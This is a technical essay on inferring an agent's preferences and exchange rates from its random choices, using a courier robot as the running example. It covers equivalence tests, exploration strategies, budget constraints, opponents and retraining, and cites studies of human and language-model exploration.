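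They also found that the method can recover the threshold and the slope, but that the fitted lapse rate is a poor estimate of the true one, because lapses are rare and most occur where ordinary errors hide them. That was enough for psychologists who wanted only the threshold and the slope, but an analyst who wants to estimate the courier's $\varepsilon$ needs many more draws at the extremes. With 200 draws at $x = 10$, the 95% interval for $\varepsilon$ runs from about 0.04 to 0.16.

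Recovery checks should include simulated robots that break the model's assumptions. If the analyst simulates an epsilon-greedy courier and fits the mixture, the fitted temperature will fall towards zero, and the price could lie almost anywhere between the last offer the robot refused and the first it accepted. An analyst who has seen this in simulation can easily recognise it in real data.

The analyst also has to test how well the curve fits the real agent's choices, because good recovery doesn't show that the model is right for that agent. Wichmann and Hill list three reasons why data points may scatter more widely around the curve than expected by chance: the curve may have the wrong shape, the choices may not be independent, or the observer may have changed during the experiment. The courier would have changed if, for example, the analyst collected some offers from one checkpoint and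 the rest from a later one.

### A test for near-indifference

No amount of data can show that a value gap is exactly zero, but an analyst can support a claim of *near-indifference*, meaning that the gap is smaller than a margin stated in advance. A non-significant result doesn't establish this. Suppose the robot takes the faster route 55 times out of 100. The log-odds are 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20, which is compatible with zero, but the 95% interval runs from −0.19 to 0.59. At temperature 1, the robot could still value the faster route more by over half a minute.

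In an *equivalence test*, the null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as the margin. The analyst claims near-indifference only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin.

Near an even split, the standard error of the log-odds is $2/\sqrt{n}$. A 95% interval of ±0.1 therefore takes about 1,600 draws. This isn't enough for a margin of 0.1, because the interval would fit inside only if the estimate were almost exactly zero. A robot with no gap at all would pass about 3% of the time. With 1,600 draws and a margin of 0.2, it would pass about 96% of the time. To keep the margin at 0.1 and give a truly indifferent robot an 80% chance of passing takes about 4,200 draws. (Many statisticians use a 90% interval here, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level and lowers the figure to about 3,400.)

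The margin should be in minutes, because any gap can fall within a margin in log-odds if the temperature is high enough. The busy-day robot at a temperature of 300 would pass a test with a margin of 0.2 in log-odds despite its gap of 3 points, and so would a robot that ignores the offers.

The analyst needs to estimate the choice curve before testing for equivalence, because its slope converts a margin in minutes into log-odds. A margin of 0.2 minutes is 0.2 in log-odds if the slope is 1, but only 0.02 if the slope is 0.1, and the test then needs a hundred times as many draws. If the data can't show that the slope differs from zero, no equivalence test at a single offer can establish indifference. Uniform exploration also multiplies the log-odds near a tie by $1 - \varepsilon$, so the analyst should multiply the log-odds margin by the same factor.

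### Adding a small bonus

A quicker test starts with an offer where the robot splits its trips evenly, then makes one option slightly better. The table starts from the 2-minute offer and adds a bonus of extra minutes saved to the faster route. Each cell gives the percentage of trips on the faster route.

| Agent | No bonus | 0.2 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy with random tie-breaking, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 50 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
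| Softmax, $\tau = 1$ | 50 | 55 | 73 | 99 |
| Softmax, $\tau = 10$ | 50 | 50.5 | 52 | 62 |
| Uniform exploration, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Incomplete preferences | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Random tie-breaking stops as soon as one option is worth more than the other, so the jump to 95% is strong evidence that the two were tied. If the robot's code always takes the first route in its list when values are equal, a bonus on the other route moves the split from 95/5 to 5/95, which is equally strong evidence of a tie.

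When the bonus is small, a softmax robot responds in proportion to it. Detecting the change from 50% to 55% takes about 800 draws with the bonus and 800 without, while detecting the change to 73% takes about 35 of each. It therefore makes sense to start with a tiny bonus only when looking for exact ties. To distinguish a high temperature from uniform exploration, the analyst has to keep increasing the bonus until the robot either responds or ignores a bonus so large that any sensible policy would accept it.

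The last row shows an agent with no single exchange rate between minutes and battery. Suppose it treats any rate from 0.5 to 3.5 minutes per battery unit as reasonable, prefers a route only if it is better at every one of those rates, and otherwise picks at random. It therefore splits its choices evenly for every offer between 0.5 and 3.5 minutes. The midpoint of that range is 2, but the agent isn't indifferent there in the way the original courier is. If two options are equally good, improving one of them should end the even split, but here the split continues until the offer has improved by more than a minute and a half from the midpoint.

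An agent that can't notice small differences has the same flat stretch. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, recall Luce's 1956 example of a long row of coffee cups, each with one gram more sugar than the one before. A drinker may be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but not between the first and the last.

A comparison without a trade-off can distinguish incomplete preferences from a threshold for noticing differences. The analyst offers two versions of the same route, one 0.2 minutes faster than the other. An agent with incomplete preferences will always take the faster version, since the two are otherwise identical. An agent that cannot notice so small a difference will still choose at random.

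Letting the agent decline to choose is also informative. Dohmen and Gerasimou let their subjects avoid or postpone a choice between lotteries at a small expected cost. Few did, mostly on harder menus, where no lottery was clearly better or the lotteries were complicated. They also cite three earlier experiments in which people chose more consistently when they didn't have to choose, which suggests that forcing a choice makes some incomparability look like noise.

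### Noise that isn't centred on the true price

The midpoint equals the agent's true indifference value only if noise is equally likely to push the agent either way. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this condition matters. In its model, a person choosing between a lottery and a sure payment has a true indifference value, adds random noise to it, and takes the payment if it exceeds the noisy value.

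The midpoint depends on the median of the noise, not its mean. If the noise only has to average zero, the person could choose the payment with any probability, whichever option they prefer. If it is also symmetric and continuous, its median is zero too, so the person chooses the payment exactly half the time at the true indifference value and at least half the time above it.

The courier can break this condition if it reacts to traffic readings that the log omits. Suppose the listed time saving is right on average, but the faster route saves half a minute less than listed on 80% of days and 2 minutes more on the other 20%. A courier that takes the faster route whenever it actually saves more than 2 minutes will take it on 20% of days for any listed saving between 0 and 2.5 minutes, and on every day above that. The curve passes 50% at 2.5 minutes, so an analyst would overstate the courier's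 2-minute threshold by a quarter.

The objection doesn't apply to a true softmax policy, because its curve is symmetric. In the economists' version, the same curve comes from the difference between two independent Gumbel shocks, which is also symmetric. The objection could still apply to agents whose randomness has another source.

The curve provides a partial check, because symmetric noise makes the probabilities at equal distances above and below the midpoint add up to 100%. For the courier with traffic readings, they are 20% at 1.5 minutes and 100% at 3.5 minutes, which add up to 120%, so the noise isn't symmetric. Passing the check doesn't prove that the midpoint marks indifference, because a constant lean toward one option shifts the curve without making it asymmetric.

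An analyst who trusts that the noise averages zero can use the mean threshold instead of the median. The choice curve gives the share of days on which the robot's threshold is below each offer. In the traffic example, the threshold is 0 on 20% of days and 2.5 on the other 80%, so its mean is 2, the true value. Calculating the mean requires the whole curve, including both extremes, with any exploration floor removed first.

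Another check is to ask people to state the value that would make two options equal, rather than inferring this indifference point from their choices. Economists use both methods, which often seem to give different results. O'Donoghue and colleagues collected 323 experiments from earlier research and found 424 more in two recent papers. In about 70 to 80% of them, people chose the safer option more often than their stated values implied.

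They argue that this is weaker evidence against stable preferences than it looks, because the two methods may have different amounts of noise. If both kinds of noise are symmetric, a person with stable preferences should favour the same option under both methods, but not necessarily with the same probability. Stable preferences constrain averages over many people even less. Under their strictest assumptions about noise and how people differ, 80 to 90% of the experiments were statistically consistent with stable preferences.

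O'Donoghue and colleagues used richer data, in which the same people had both made choices and stated values, and their results were less reassuring. Assuming that preferences and noise follow normal distributions, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. Choices implied more caution than stated values in roughly half of the groups, and less in the rest. A rejection could also mean that the noise isn't normal, so it doesn't show which assumption failed.

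An analyst could ask a language-model dispatcher both to choose between two routes and to name the saving that would make them equally good. The two methods may well give different probabilities. But if, over many repetitions, the typical saving it names is clearly larger than the one on offer and it still usually takes the offer, or the reverse, then either the noise is biased in one direction or the dispatcher has no stable price. Comparing one model at a time avoids mismatches that averaging over many models could create.

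### Letting the agent state indifference

An agent can't report that it is indifferent in a forced choice. Some experiments have given people that option, and the results show that stated indifference is noisy too.

Duffy and Smith paid 113 people to pick the longer of two lines. Length stood in for value, so the researchers knew the correct answer on every trial. The longer line was always 240 pixels, and the other was 1 to 30 pixels shorter. Each person saw each of 12 pairs five times with two options, and five times with a third option that let the computer flip a coin. Participants knew that one line was always longer.

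When the lines differed by 1 pixel, people forced to choose picked the longer one 49.7% of the time, even though it paid 33 cents more. They split evenly because they couldn't see which line was longer, not because they were indifferent between the payoffs. When they could choose the coin flip instead, they did so on only 19% of trials with the 1-pixel difference and 2% of trials with a 30-pixel difference.

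People also stated indifference inconsistently. In 518 cases, a person chose the coin flip at least once for a given pair, but they chose it all five times in only three of those cases. Choosing the coin flip also correlated with risk aversion and with how favourable people thought the flip was, so it partly reflected attitudes to the coin. A single statement of indifference is therefore weak evidence, just as a single choice is.

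Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, used rewards to make statements of indifference more meaningful. He offered 138 people 50 menus of gift cards and let them select as many options as they liked from each. At the end, he drew one menu at random. Someone who had selected everything on it received a random item and kept all of their cash. Someone who had selected only some options could choose again, but lost part of their cash if they chose something they had left out. Selecting everything was therefore safe only for someone who didn't mind which item they got.

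Of the 138 people, 100 made choices reasonably close to maximising a ranking that allows ties, and 83% of those had at least one tie in their best-fitting ranking. On menus with two options, people selected both 16% of the time. An indifferent person loses nothing by selecting a single option, so the rewards discourage false claims of indifference more than they encourage true ones. True ties may therefore be more common than the selections suggest.

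Price lists give evidence closer to the courier's choice curve. Duffy and Smith describe an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva that used such a list, in which people compared a lottery with a series of sure payments and could ask for a random draw between the two. Someone who maximises expected utility should ask for the draw for at most one payment, at the indifference point, but more than 70% of people asked for it for two or more. They may have been indifferent across a wide range of payments, found the options hard to compare, or liked randomness itself.

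A language-model dispatcher could also be given a third answer, such as "either route is fine". The analyst would repeat the question at every value of $x$ and plot how often the dispatcher gives this answer. A narrow peak where the forced choices cross 50% would support a tie at that point. A broad plateau would suggest a threshold or incomplete preferences, and a rate that stays the same at $x = 10$ would suggest a habit of giving that answer.

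## Recognising randomness caused by information gathering, constraints or opponents

Fitting a choice curve assumes that an agent's randomness is noise around a stable price. But an agent may also randomise because it is still learning what its options are worth, because a mixture keeps it within a budget, or because an opponent could exploit a predictable choice. In these cases, its action probabilities can change a lot while its preferences stay the same.

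### Exploration that depends on uncertainty

Until now the courier has known how long each route takes. Suppose it has to learn this from its own trips, and keeps an estimate of each route's value and a standard deviation for the estimate's uncertainty. A common rule for such an agent is *Thompson sampling*. Before each trip, the agent draws one plausible value for every route from its current beliefs and takes the route with the highest draw. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) explain in *Learning from a Bandit Learner* that the agent therefore chooses each route with exactly the probability it currently assigns to that route being the best.

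For two routes with independent normal beliefs, a believed gap of $\Delta$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the probability of taking the better-looking route is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A believed gap of 1 gives 76% when both standard deviations are 1. When both are 0.1, the courier takes the worse-looking route about once in a trillion trips. If trip times vary with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, 25 trips on each route bring the uncertainty down to 1, and 2,500 bring it down to 0.1.

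Uncertainty takes the place of temperature in this formula, and it differs between junctions. At the two junctions from the earlier examples, the gaps are 1 (for a minute) and 2 (for a battery unit). If the courier is equally uncertain at both, applying the inverse of $\Phi$ to the two probabilities and dividing the results correctly shows that a battery unit is worth 2 minutes. (Dividing log-odds gives 2.13, because $\Phi$ has a slightly different shape from a softmax.) If the courier has made four times as many trips through the battery junction, its standard deviations there are half as large, and the same calculation wrongly gives 4 minutes.

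With two routes, an even split still means the courier believes the routes are equally valuable, however uncertain each value is. This inference fails with three routes. If all three have the same believed value but standard deviations of 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the courier takes the most uncertain route 48% of the time and each of the others 26%. An analyst who assumed a softmax policy at temperature 1 would wrongly infer that the courier values the most uncertain route 0.6 more than the others.

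Psychologists count Thompson sampling as *random exploration*, because the agent explores by choosing more variably. In *directed exploration*, the agent instead adds a bonus to options it knows less about. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula from earlier work by Gershman that allows for both:

$$P = \Phi\!\left(w_1 \Delta + w_2(\sigma_1 - \sigma_2) + w_3\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right).$$

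The first term behaves much like a softmax, the second is the uncertainty bonus, and the third is Thompson sampling. If $w_2$ is positive, the agent chooses both options equally often when the less familiar one is worse by just enough to cancel the bonus, so its indifference point is not where the options have equal value.

### Changing how useful information will be

An analyst can detect exploration by changing how useful new information will be while keeping the current values fixed. Suppose a new road opens that uses as much battery as the ring road. The courier thinks the new road is equally likely to be 4 minutes faster or 6 minutes slower, so it is 1 minute slower on average. The courier should take the ring road on its last delivery, but with six deliveries left, it should try the new road first. Trying it loses 1 minute on average, but half the time it reveals a saving of 4 minutes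 on each of the other five deliveries, which is worth 10 minutes on average. An analyst who ignored the later deliveries would see the courier choose a road that is slower on average and saves no battery.

Psychologists use the same idea in the *Horizon Task*, which *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. In each game, a person chooses between two slot machines whose average payouts differ by 4 to 30 points. The instructions dictate the first four choices, so that the person sees either two payouts from each machine or one from one machine and three from the other. The person then makes either one free choice or six, and knows in advance which it will be. The comparison uses only the first free choice. At that point the person has the same information in both conditions, but can benefit from learning more only in the six-choice condition.

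The standard model of this choice is

$$P(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta R + \alpha\,\Delta I + B)/\eta}},$$

where $\Delta R$ is the difference in average observed payout, $\Delta I$ is 1 if machine $a$ is the less familiar one, −1 if it is the more familiar one and 0 if the person has seen both equally often, and $B$ is a bias towards one side. The information bonus $\alpha$ measures directed exploration and the noise $\eta$ measures random exploration. Both were higher when six choices remained.

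The design suggests how to measure an exploring agent's price. When the agent knows both options equally well, $\Delta I$ is zero and the bonus drops out, so exploration flattens the choice curve without moving its midpoint. When one option is less familiar, the midpoint shifts by $\alpha$. It is therefore safest to offer options the agent knows equally well, at the end of an episode, when it has no further use for information.

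However, the horizon test cannot detect plain Thompson sampling, because that rule doesn't depend on how many choices remain. A courier with a believed gap of 1 and standard deviations of 1 takes the better-looking route 76% of the time whether it has one delivery left or a thousand. The analyst instead has to reduce the agent's uncertainty directly by showing it more outcomes whose average matches its current estimates. A Thompson sampler will then choose the better-looking route more often, while a softmax agent at a fixed temperature will choose it as often as before.

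*Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) proves that more uncertainty doesn't always make exploring more worthwhile. In the proof, an agent can keep an option whose value drifts over time and whose outcomes are noisy, or give it up for good in return for a fixed salary. The salary that would make the agent indifferent equals the option's estimated value plus an exploration bonus. For a given level of current uncertainty, this bonus never falls when the option's value drifts faster and never rises when its outcomes become noisier, because the agent learns less from noisier outcomes.

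An analyst can also lower the value of information by telling the agent that future outcomes will be noisier. An agent that weighs the value of information should then explore less. A Thompson sampler won't respond at first, but will explore more once the noise makes its estimates less certain.

### Whether the extra variability is random

The noise $\eta$ includes everything the model leaves out, so a higher value at long horizons doesn't establish that people choose at random. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, tested whether they do by showing people the same game twice, several minutes apart, without telling them. The dictated choices and their payouts were identical both times. They analysed 65 people, after excluding 15 who hadn't done clearly better than chance.

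If a person takes the lower-paying machine with probability $p$, the two choices should differ in a fraction $2p(1-p)$ of the pairs if the noise is independent each time, and in none of them if the noise is a fixed reaction to what is on the screen. At both horizons, people's choices differed at a rate between these two predictions. Wang and Wilson estimated that the game accounted for at least 14% of the variability (95% interval 5% to 29%), which leaves up to 86% for randomness.

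The 86% is an upper limit because it includes everything that changed between the two showings, such as where the person was looking or what had happened in earlier games. The fitting method also underestimates how much the fixed reaction varies. On simulated data, it recovered only about 68% of the true standard deviation, and correcting for that would raise the 14% to roughly 26%.

Both kinds of noise grew by about the same proportion at the long horizon. Wang and Wilson suggest that reward influenced people's choices less when more choices lay ahead, which is equivalent to a higher temperature. Anyone comparing log-odds across horizons would therefore see a smaller gap at the long horizon, even though the payouts hadn't changed.

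Luo and colleagues used more flexible models to look for hidden patterns. They combined data from earlier studies, covering 1,392 people and 1,270,695 trials. The main analyses use the first free choice in each of 169,376 games, and the remaining trials are dictated or later choices. They trained several kinds of neural network on part of the data and tested them on the rest. If the long-horizon choices followed a pattern too complicated for the standard model, the networks should have narrowed the difference in accuracy between horizons.

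| Model | Correct, one choice left | Correct, six choices left | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, one fit for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% | 7.5 |
| Networks, not told who was choosing | 81.1% | 73.1% | 8.0 |
| Standard model, fitted to each person | 79.9% | 73.7% | 6.1 |
| Networks, told who was choosing | 81.9% | 75.9% | 6.0 |
| Networks, each person's first game only | 82.8% | 75.3% | 7.5 |
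| Networks with a memory of earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% | 5.4 |

(The differences were calculated from unrounded figures.) Networks given the identity of the person choosing assigned noticeably better probabilities than the standard model, but the difference between horizons hardly changed. In the long games, choices became more predictable as the end approached, but even the last choice was less predictable than a short-horizon choice, although new information is of no use after either. This may be because the network had to predict later choices from its own earlier predictions instead of from what the person had done.

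According to the paper's discussion, the remaining difference doesn't by itself establish true randomness, although the title makes a stronger claim. The networks could only find patterns in the recorded data, which didn't include gaze, fidgeting or boredom. With a trained agent, an analyst can avoid this limitation by replaying a saved state, as in the earlier check for hidden inputs.

### Trained agents that explore within an episode

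An agent can explore within an episode even after its weights have stopped changing. Binz and Schulz trained recurrent networks on large numbers of slot-machine problems. Each network received its last action and payout as inputs, so it could track the current machines in its internal state. They also limited each network's *description length*, the amount of information needed to store it.

In the Horizon Task, these networks used more directed and more random exploration at the long horizon. Horizon explained about 20% of the variance in directed exploration, but only about 3% in random exploration. Networks with longer descriptions adjusted their directed exploration more to the horizon, but description length made no difference to how they adjusted their random exploration.

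On a separate two-machine task, the networks with the shortest descriptions chose like a very noisy softmax, while those with longer descriptions chose increasingly like Thompson samplers. All of them had trained for the same reward, so an analyst who knew only the reward would not know which formula converts their choice probabilities into value gaps.

Whether an agent learns to explore depends on its training. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* describes work by Lange and Sprekeler in which trained agents either explored or followed fixed habits, depending on how varied and complex the tasks were and how long the agent had in each. A courier trained only on single deliveries may ignore the horizon because it never needed to consider it. Such an agent's failure to respond to the test isn't evidence that its randomness comes from ties.

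The same applies to language models. According to *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), ordinary reinforcement learning often produces a fixed policy that adapts poorly to new tasks, while training an agent to do well across a range of tasks encourages it to gather information first and use it later.

*CogBench* (2024) applies the Horizon Task to language models. It counts choosing the lower-paying option as random exploration when the model has seen both options equally often, and choosing the less familiar option as directed exploration when it has seen one more often. At a single horizon, these counts include ordinary mistakes and preferences for a label, so only the change between horizons is good evidence of exploration. Even that change can mislead if the model was trained on people's choices, because it could reproduce the human pattern by imitation. *Not Yet AlphaFold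 for the Mind* (2025) gives the task to one such language model, Centaur, which was trained on choices from psychology experiments.

*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares people with 2024 and 2025 models from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families, tested with and without reasoning before each answer. In a simple task with two options and stable payouts, reasoning raised the models' directed exploration to roughly human levels. In a harder task with four options and drifting payouts, the models explored less effectively than people even with reasoning. An analyst who turns reasoning on between two measurements may therefore see a model's choices change even though its valuation of the options hasn't.

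Sampling adds randomness to a language model's choices. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) ran its tests at temperature 0 as well as 1, because at 0 any exploration has to come from the model's response to what it has seen. Running both horizons at temperature 0 would likewise separate sampling noise from exploration that responds to earlier observations.

### Recovering values from an agent that is still learning

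Exploration can also help the analyst, because how an agent gives up on an option depends on how bad the option is. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) calls estimating rewards from this behaviour the *inverse bandit* problem, after the slot-machine tasks known as bandits. The observer sees the learner's sequence of actions but none of its rewards.

One learning rule they study, successive elimination, tries every remaining option in turn and drops an option once its average reward falls far enough below the leader's. In a run of $T$ choices with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall required after $n$ tries of each option is

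$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}.$$

The observer can see when the learner drops an option. The option's shortfall must have just reached the threshold, so the threshold at that moment is an estimate of the gap.

Suppose the courier uses this learning rule for 10,000 choices at each junction. If it drops the slower route after 1,000 tries, the estimated gap is 0.27. If it drops the battery-hungry route after 250 tries, the estimated gap is 0.54. The ratio of the gaps gives an exchange rate of 2 between battery use and time. Guo and colleagues note that an observer who doesn't know the constants in the rule can still recover all the gaps up to a common scale, which is enough to calculate the exchange rate.

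A second rule, upper confidence bounds, adds an allowance for uncertainty to each option's average and takes the option with the highest total. Just before the learner switches options, the two totals are nearly equal, so the gap between the options' estimated values is roughly the difference between their allowances. The observer can calculate that difference from the number of tries. The switch therefore doesn't show that the learner values the two options equally.

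Guo and colleagues prove a limit on any such method. If the learner is expected to try an inferior option $n$ times, there is always a pair of problems where the average error is at least $1/(16\sqrt{n})$ on one of the two. Their estimators come within a constant and a logarithmic factor of this bound. Good estimates therefore require a learner that keeps trying inferior options, but efficient learners avoid doing so. The number of tries typically grows with the logarithm of the total number of choices, so going from 10,000 choices to 100 million only doubles it and cuts the achievable error by about 30%. The worst options are the hardest to value because the learner abandons them soonest.

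The observer also has to know roughly how the agent learns. An agent that chooses uniformly at random for a fixed period and then commits to the best option reveals nothing about the size of the value gaps between options, because neither the length of the period nor the choices within it depend on those gaps. Even with a suitable learner, an estimate based only on how many times each option was tried doesn't converge to the true gap, however long the run.

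Guo and colleagues leave learners that randomise for future work. Petriconi and colleagues take up this case, and they estimate the gaps the learner believes in instead of the true ones. They consider rules that choose option $a$ with probability

$$q_a = v\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \kappa}{\sigma_a}\right),$$

where $\mu_a$ is the estimated value, $\sigma_a$ its standard deviation, $v$ a known increasing function, and $\kappa$ whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applying the inverse of $v$ to two probabilities, multiplying each result by its $\sigma$ and subtracting removes $\kappa$ and leaves the believed gap. The observer can calculate each $\sigma$ from the action log, given the learner's initial uncertainty and the noise in the rewards.

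These rules only approximate Thompson sampling. With two equally uncertain routes, the version in which $v$ is $\Phi$ would overstate a Thompson sampler's gap by 41%, though the error cancels out of a ratio. Inverting the exact formula given earlier is better for two routes. The table shows the results of doing this for a believed gap of 1, using 1,000 choices made while the courier's beliefs stay fixed.

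| Standard deviation of each estimate | Choices of the better-looking route | Standard error of the recovered gap | Chance that the other route never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.06 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 0.04 | about 0 |
| 0.3 | 99.1% | 0.05 | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 99.98% | Usually only a lower bound | 82% |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | Only a lower bound | nearly 100% |

Recovery works well until the courier almost stops taking the other route, then fails abruptly. Petriconi and colleagues prove that small errors in the estimated probabilities cause increasingly large errors in the gap as choice concentrates on one option. They therefore use only rounds in which each option has at least a minimum probability. Raising the minimum makes the estimates more stable but leaves fewer rounds.

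Collecting enough choices made under fixed beliefs is also hard, because a learner updates its beliefs as it goes. In simulations by Petriconi and colleagues, the learner updated only after every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices. Longer batches gave better estimates of the probabilities but slowed the learning. An analyst who can save the agent's state and replay it doesn't face this trade-off.

The gap that the courier believes exists between two routes may reflect estimation error as well as its preferences. After 25 trips on each route, its estimate of the difference has a standard deviation of 1.4 minutes, so it could easily believe in a gap of 1 minute between two equally good routes. If the analyst divides believed gaps by the routes' true times and battery use, the courier's bad luck on a few trips will look like an unusual trade-off between time and battery use. The analyst should instead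 use the times and battery use that the courier expects.

### When a budget determines the mix

A constrained agent may randomise even when it has nothing left to learn. Suppose a fast delivery earns 10 points and uses 4 battery units, while a slow one earns 6 points and uses 2. The engineers limit battery use to an average of $b$ units per delivery rather than penalising it in the reward.

If the courier makes a share $p$ of its deliveries fast, it earns $6 + 4p$ points and uses $2 + 2p$ units on average. It should use as much battery as the limit allows, so for budgets between 2 and 4 the best share is

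$$p = \frac{b-2}{2}.$$

A budget of 3 gives a 50/50 mix and a budget of 3.5 gives 75/25. The extra half unit of battery earns one more point, so the shadow price of battery is 2 points per unit in both cases. If we subtract this price for each unit of battery used, a fast delivery is worth $10 - 8 = 2$ and a slow one $6 - 4 = 2$. The courier is indifferent between them at this price whatever its mix, and we can infer the budget from the mix.

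| Average battery budget | Fast deliveries | Average earnings | Shadow price | Price read as softmax, $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 25% | 7 | 2 | 2.55 |
| 3 | 50% | 8 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3.5 | 75% | 9 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 100% | 10 | 0 | No finite value |

The softmax interpretation is correct at a budget of 3 only because the mix happens to be even. In the bottom row, where the budget is 5, the limit no longer matters and the courier gives up nothing to save battery. This shows that the trade-off comes from the constraint, not from the courier's preferences.

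An analyst can recognise a budget by changing the rewards and the resource use separately and retraining the agent after each change. With a battery budget of 3, raising the reward for a fast delivery from 10 to 10.5 leaves the mix at 50/50, although the shadow price rises to 2.25. Raising a fast delivery's battery use from 4 to 5 lowers its share to a third. A softmax agent with a battery penalty in its reward would change its mix in both cases.

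The training log may contain the shadow price. Engineers often train a constrained agent by adjusting this price until average use meets the limit, much as soft actor-critic tunes its temperature. The courier does best by always delivering fast at a price of 1.9 and always delivering slowly at 2.1, so the price may keep oscillating around 2. A single checkpoint may show a 100/0 split, so the average price over late training is a better guide than the split.

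A standard theorem limits how much randomness an optimal policy needs to satisfy constraints. If a problem has finitely many states and actions, and some policy can meet all $m$ limits on expected discounted costs, then some optimal policy randomises in at most $m$ states.

For the proof, let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Total reward and total costs are both linear in these numbers, so finding the best policy is a linear programme. It has one equation per state, which balances arrivals against departures, and one for each of the $m$ limits. If a linear programme has an optimal solution, it has one with no more positive variables than equations. Every state the agent visits needs at least one positive variable, for the action taken there. At most $m$ other positive variables remain, and each state where the agent randomises needs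 at least one of them.

A courier with a single battery budget and a thousand junctions therefore needs to randomise at only one of them. It might randomise at more if several optimal policies exist, but the budget doesn't explain choices that vary at hundreds of junctions. The theorem doesn't cover the minimum-entropy constraint in soft actor-critic, because entropy isn't linear in $x$. That constraint normally makes the policy random everywhere.

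The courier could also meet an average budget without randomness, by alternating fast and slow deliveries or tracking its battery use. Its log would still show a 50/50 split. The order of the choices can reveal the pattern, because about a quarter of consecutive pairs would both be fast if the choices were random and independent, but none would be under strict alternation.

### When an opponent determines the mix

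In a game, an agent may randomise because an opponent could exploit any predictable choice. Suppose a thief waits on either the ring road or the hill, and robs the courier of 10 points if it comes that way. Apart from the risk of robbery, the ring road is 3 points better than the hill on a busy day.

If the courier always took the ring road, the thief would always wait there and the courier would do better on the hill, so neither can settle on one road. In equilibrium, each player randomises with probabilities that make the other indifferent between the roads, since a player who strictly preferred one road would always choose it.

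Let the courier take the ring road with probability $p$, and let a robbery be worth $g_R$ to the thief on the ring road and $g_H$ on the hill. The thief expects $p\,g_R$ from waiting on the ring road and $(1-p)\,g_H$ from waiting on the hill. These are equal when

$$p = \frac{g_H}{g_R + g_H}.$$

The courier's own payoffs determine what the thief does, and don't appear in this formula. If $\Delta$ is the ring road's advantage and the thief waits there with probability $q$, the courier is indifferent when $\Delta - 10q = -10(1-q)$, or $q = (10+\Delta)/20$.

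| Ring road's advantage to the courier | Thief's gain, ring road / hill | Courier takes the ring road | Thief waits on the ring road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 / 1 | 50% | 65% |
| 0 | 1 / 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 / 3 | 75% | 65% |

Going from a clear day to a busy one raises the ring road's advantage from 0 to 3 but doesn't change the courier's mix. Tripling the thief's gain on the hill moves the mix from 50% to 75%. Once we include the risk of robbery, the courier is indifferent between the roads in every row, so an even split does reflect equal values here. But those values depend on the thief, and an analyst who left the thief out would again infer a value of half a minute from the busy-day split.

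This result holds only if both players respond exactly to their payoffs. If both follow softmax policies at temperature 1 and the thief gains 1 on either road, the courier takes the ring road 50% of the time on clear days and 71% on busy days. The courier's values then affect how often it takes each road, but much less than they would without a thief, when it would take the ring road 95% of the time on busy days.

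The analyst can test for an opponent's influence by replacing the thief with one that always waits on the ring road. A courier that observes this and adapts will move entirely to the hill. One that only learned a fixed mix in training will keep splitting 50/50, and the analyst would have to retrain it against a thief with different gains. If its mix then follows the thief's gains and ignores changes in the routes' own times, the analyst can infer the thief's payoffs from the probabilities. The analyst has to infer the courier's own values from choices made where there is no thief.

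## Fixing the scale and confirming equal values with further evidence

Suppose the analyst has ruled out learning, budgets and opponents as explanations, and the courier still takes the ring road slightly more often than the hill, with log-odds of 0.2. Depending on the temperature, that could be a gap of six seconds or four minutes. If nobody can alter the routes, the analyst can't vary the trade-off and plot a choice curve. Other evidence has to come from retraining the agent, forcing its actions, looking inside its networks, changing its environment or timing its decisions.

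### Retraining with a known bonus

The engineers retrain the courier with its original settings, except that taking the ring road now earns an extra $b$ points. In a softmax policy this raises the log-odds by $b/\tau$. If $L_0$ and $L_1$ are the log-odds without and with the bonus, then

$$\tau = \frac{b}{L_1 - L_0}, \qquad \text{gap} = \tau L_0.$$

If a bonus of 0.5 moves the log-odds from 0.2 to 1.2, the temperature is 0.5 and the original gap was 0.1. This gap is in points of reward if the bonus was added during training. Small bonuses offered to a robot after training show instead how it trades one good for another.

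With 1,000 choices from each version, the standard error is about 10% for the temperature and 0.04 for the gap. With only 100 choices each, the gap's standard error is 0.12, so the analyst couldn't rule out a gap of zero. A bonus of 1.4 would cut the temperature's error to about 6%. Much larger bonuses increase the error because the policy then chooses the hill too rarely for a precise estimate.

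Both versions must finish training before the formula is applied. Suppose the engineers continue from the original policy, using the two-route update described earlier. By time 3 (the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates), the log-odds have reached only 0.7, and the formula gives a temperature of 1 and a gap of 0.2, both double their true values. By time 15, the log-odds have reached 1.15, and the formula gives a temperature of 0.53.

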